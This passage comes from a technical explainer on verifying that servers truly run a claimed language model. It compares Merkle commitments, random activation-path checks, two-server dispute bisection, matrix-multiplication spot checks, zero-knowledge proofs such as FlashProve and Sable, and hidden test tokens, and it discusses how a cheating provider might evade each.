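3. It hashes *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ together to get the root, and sends the root to the client.

If the client asks for the third value, the server reveals −0.1 along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The client hashes −0.1 to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ and then with *h*₁₂, and checks that the result equals the root. A server that claims the value was 0.3 would need a different root. With about a million values, an opening takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

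The root doesn't show that any of the values are right. The client has to check them against the model's equations. For example, if the model computes the third value as three times the first minus the second, the client asks for all three and confirms that 3 × 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.1.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol based on this idea. Someone publishes a root for the correct weights, and for each request the server sends its output and a root for all its activations. The client picks one of the numbers in the output at random and checks it against the numbers used to compute it. It then picks one of those and checks it the same way, continuing back to the input.

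The researchers chose a whole path because a check at one random place often missed a substituted model. The activations of the two models they compared differed mainly in the later layers, so a check in an early layer usually passed.

Proving a path takes milliseconds, whereas the cryptographic proofs the researchers compared it with take minutes. In tests with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check always detected a model that behaved very differently from the right one. The researchers also tried to forge activations that would pass, for example by swapping the most and least likely next tokens and adjusting the earlier values to fit. They tested millions of paths, and none of the forgeries passed.

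These results provide little evidence about a server that alters as few numbers as possible. If it falsifies one number in a layer of 4,096, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it. The client would need to check more than 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave protection against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem. Their protocol works best where a server owner who regularly runs a cheaper model will eventually be caught and lose a deposit.

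Baser and colleagues commit to activations as polynomials in several variables, which keeps openings short. They check the layers that matter most for the output, which they identify from statistics of the weights. With LLaMA-2, this added 0.97% to the server's time, and the client's checks took 0.12% of the inference time. They report up to 48% better robustness to tailored attacks than the best earlier method, which needed a GPU for verification.

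The scheme needs a trusted party to generate public parameters from a secret and then destroy the secret, since anyone who kept it could open a commitment to false values. As with a Merkle tree, a valid opening shows only that the server committed to a value, so the chance of catching a wrong output still depends on which layers the client checks.

### When two servers disagree

Suppose two servers run the same 16 blocks on the same input and commit to their activations after each block. If their outputs differ, a referee can find out which server is wrong without repeating all the work.

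- After block 8 their activations match, so the first difference is in blocks 9 to 16.
- After block 12 they differ, so it is in blocks 9 to 12.
- After block 10 they match, so it is in block 11 or 12.
- After block 11 they differ, so it is in block 11.

The referee then searches inside block 11 in the same way until one small operation is left, and computes that operation itself. Doubling the size of the model adds just one more comparison.

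Anchuri and colleagues designed a protocol of this type for neural networks. It assumes that at least one of the two servers is honest. If one person owns both, the servers can return the same false output without causing a dispute. Solberg points out that such schemes also require deterministic computation. Otherwise, a rounding difference could cause a dispute between two honest servers with different cards. A swarm with mixed hardware would therefore need integer arithmetic or a carefully chosen tolerance at each step.

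### Checking every multiplication

A client can also check all of a server's matrix multiplications with much less computation than doing them would take. If a server claims that multiplying the vector (4, 5) by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) gives (13, 15), the client picks random weights for the rows, say 1 and 2. The weighted sum of the rows is (2, 7), and multiplying it by the vector gives 2 × 4 + 7 × 5 = 43. The weighted sum of the claimed results is 13 + 2 × 15 = 43, so the claim passes. If the server had returned (13, 16), the second sum would have been 45 and the claim would have failed.

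Combining the rows normally takes as much work as the multiplication itself. Maverick, whose masks can also hide activations, avoids this by preparing an encoded version of each public matrix in advance. The encoding spreads any single error over many positions, so the client is very likely to find it by checking a few random positions. The server computes with whole numbers and does almost no extra work.

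When the client needs only integrity, the server can run the whole model and stream the result of every multiplication to the client. The client repeats the other steps, such as attention and normalization, and checks the results after each token or once at the end. Merbaum and colleagues tested this with Llama 4, an open 400-billion-parameter model. A laptop without a graphics card generated 7–15 tokens per second, and a desktop with a 16 GB card generated 24–33. Converting to whole numbers changed perplexity by only 0.2%.

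Both computers had a 1 Gbit/s connection, 40 times what a Petals client needed for BLOOM. A home user with a slower connection would get fewer tokens per second because the client must receive all the intermediate results. The server can also read the text in this mode.

### Proving the whole calculation

A cryptographic proof can cover every step without the client repeating any of them. The server writes the calculation as a set of equations between whole numbers and commits to all the values in them. It then multiplies the error in each equation by a random number that it couldn't have predicted, adds up the results and proves that the total is zero. If even one equation among billions is wrong, the total will almost certainly not be zero. The random path of Anchuri and colleagues would probably miss such an error.

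A zero-knowledge proof shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For language models, the statement is usually that the output follows from a given prompt, a public architecture and weights that the provider has committed to but keeps secret.

Until recently, proving that a machine had computed a model's layers correctly was far too slow for ordinary use. When Pal and colleagues ran zkLLM, a system from 2024, on Llama-2-7B, it took 370 seconds to prove one pass over a 128-token prompt. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which works with Llama 4. According to Merbaum and colleagues, FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token after 1,024 tokens, and about 21 seconds to verify the proof. Batching requests makes it more efficient, at about 111 tokens per second in batches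 of 24.

Sable drops the zero-knowledge property, which open-weight models don't need. It proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one workstation graphics card. The proof covers every generated token, the random choices and the point where the reply ends. Solberg notes that FlashProve, by comparison, checks only one token by default and accepts a reply that someone has cut short.

Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or about $16 per million. That is about 280 times what BeeNet pays its workers for the same output, so a network with BeeNet's prices could afford to prove only a small share of its replies. The 4,096-token proof is about 141 MB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. The prover needed up to 188 GB of ordinary memory, compared with 16 GB for a Petals server.

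### Can a valid proof hide a smaller model?

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a provider that keeps its weights secret can produce valid proofs while running a much smaller model than it advertises. If the right matrices in a transformer block contain only zeros, the block passes the vector on unchanged. A provider could add 32 such blocks to a 32-block model and advertise it as twice as deep. It would skip the added blocks when answering users, but the output would still satisfy all the equations of the larger model, so the proofs would be valid.

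The proofs are sound, but they show only that the output is consistent with the committed weights, not whether those weights are any good or how much work the provider did.

Gong and colleagues exclude models with public weights from their attack, which shouldn't work in a swarm if clients check the commitment. In Sable, a fixed program converts the published model to whole numbers, and the commitment is the root of a Merkle tree over the result. Anyone with the model's files can compute the same root, and a model with empty blocks would have a different one. An owner may still find a way to compute exactly the right activations with less work than expected, but this doesn't hurt the client.

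Clients need a trustworthy source for the root. Someone whose computer is too small for the model may not want to download hundreds of gigabytes to calculate the 32-byte root themselves. They could compare roots from several independent publishers, but should not just accept the one a server provides. A private adapter would need a separate commitment, since it isn't part of the published files.

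### Proofs for ordinary floating-point inference

Sable and FlashProve both prove an integer version of a model, so a provider that serves any other version risks giving replies it can't prove. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's project despite its name, tries to prove ordinary floating-point inference with secret weights. The provider records activations while it answers, commits to them, and later proves a random sample of the calculations to within a rounding tolerance. Each sampled calculation starts from its recorded input, so rounding differences don't build up.

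The guarantee is much weaker than the word "proof" suggests, because by default a provider can get just under half of the computation and just under half of the tokens wrong and still pass. If exactly half is wrong, each sampled calculation has an even chance of exposing the cheating. The system takes 105 samples for each of three kinds of check to allow for a provider that retries up to 2⁶⁴ times in the hope of a lucky sample. Lowering the tolerated share of errors to 10% requires 691 samples of each kind and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof.

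This is enough to catch a provider that answers with a much smaller model. It doesn't protect against a changed dose in a medical reply, and Song states that detecting small changes to the output is not one of the system's goals. If one proof covered a chain of 22 equal servers, a single server's entire computation would be under 5% of the total, well within the default tolerance, so each server would have to provide its own proof.

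The claims also depend on several assumptions:

- Every GPU operation stays within its stated rounding limits. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix multiplication exceeded them.
- Common ways of saving money produce enough wrong results to cross the threshold. This has to be measured for each model.
- Providers don't use tricks designed specifically to fool the checks. Song estimates that one such trick could avoid about 70% of the work of processing a prompt, and its effect on the reply is unknown.
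- The faster version of the system really hides everything it should. Song lists the proof of this as unfinished.

Much of the protocol's mathematics has computer-checked proofs, but the proofs can't show that a particular GPU stays within its rounding limits. The prototype is also slow. It took 450 seconds on a GPU to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using about half the default number of samples.

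### Hiding the test inside a private request

If a server can't read the requests it receives, its owner can't recognize which ones are a validator's tests. Pal and colleagues use this to add verification to private inference with little overhead.

1. The client inserts three test tokens at random positions in the prompt.
2. It changes the attention settings so that the test tokens and the real ones can't influence each other.
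3. It sends everything through a private method such as MPC or homomorphic encryption.
4. It compares the scores at the test positions with correct ones that a trusted party computed in advance.

A server that substitutes another model gets the test scores wrong. With a 100-token prompt and three tests, it has about one chance in 177,000 of guessing all three test positions. But under MPC, the servers can tell the positions apart even though they can't read them, so a server can skip just one. If it picks one of the 103 positions at random, it avoids all three tests 97% of the time.

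The second version of the protocol therefore also marks the real tokens. The client mixes one of 100 secret noise patterns into their vectors, and a small trained program tries to recognize the pattern in the model's output at every position. A server that skips a position has at most a 1% chance of producing the right pattern there. On Llama-3.2-1B, the noise didn't make the model's predictions worse.

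The recognition program is right about 99% of the time, but the protocol requires a correct answer at every position. If mistakes are independent, an honest server given a 128-token prompt passes only 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28% of the time. Allowing a few mistakes would fix this, but would also let a server skip a few positions.

With SIGMA, an MPC system for two servers, the second version took 22 seconds per generated token on Llama-2-7B, about a fifteenth of zkLLM's time. Sable is now 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, so speed is no longer a reason to choose this method over a proof. The method's main advantage is that it also keeps the prompt private, as long as the two servers don't collude.

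In *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) report a protocol that provides both privacy and integrity and is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA. It also needs two servers that don't collude, but allows both to be malicious. The client checks results using data that the model's owner publishes with the weights. For Llama-2-70B, the client stores 179 MB, compared with 140 GB for the model.

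### Fitting a proof to one server's blocks

Most of these methods were designed for a provider that runs the whole model. The table shows how they would apply to a server that holds only some of the blocks. It assumes the client already has the activations each server received and returned, as in Petals.

| Method | One server's blocks? | Who else receives activations? | When does the client find an error? |
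|---|---|---|---|
| Identical reruns | yes, with a matching GPU | whoever reruns the blocks | after the rerun |
| Fingerprints | yes, but the tolerance needs new tests | whoever reruns the blocks | after the rerun |
| Random openings | yes, from the server's output back to its input | nobody, if the client checks | before using the result, but only by chance |
| Disputes between two servers | yes | the second server, and the referee for one step | once both have finished |
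| Checked multiplications | yes, one matrix at a time | nobody | before the next token, or at the end |
| Full proofs | yes, with a separate proof for each server | nobody, if the client checks | before using the result, if it waits for the proof |
| Hidden test tokens | untested for part of a model | nobody, if the servers don't collude | after each token, or at the end |

A model's layers are separate calculations, so each can be proved separately. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) does this with one constant-size proof per layer. In a chain of servers, the client would also have to check that each proof refers to the activations it actually sent and received. Otherwise, a server could prove that it calculated correctly on some other input.

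An outside auditor can learn part of the prompt even from checking a single number. In an ordinary layer, the auditor needs all the inputs used to compute that number, and those inputs may be a complete activation vector for one token.

If a server processes the prompt incorrectly and then computes every later step correctly from the resulting attention cache, a check of only the latest step will pass. The server therefore has to commit to its cache from the start of the session, and the client has to check the computation for the prompt as well as the reply.
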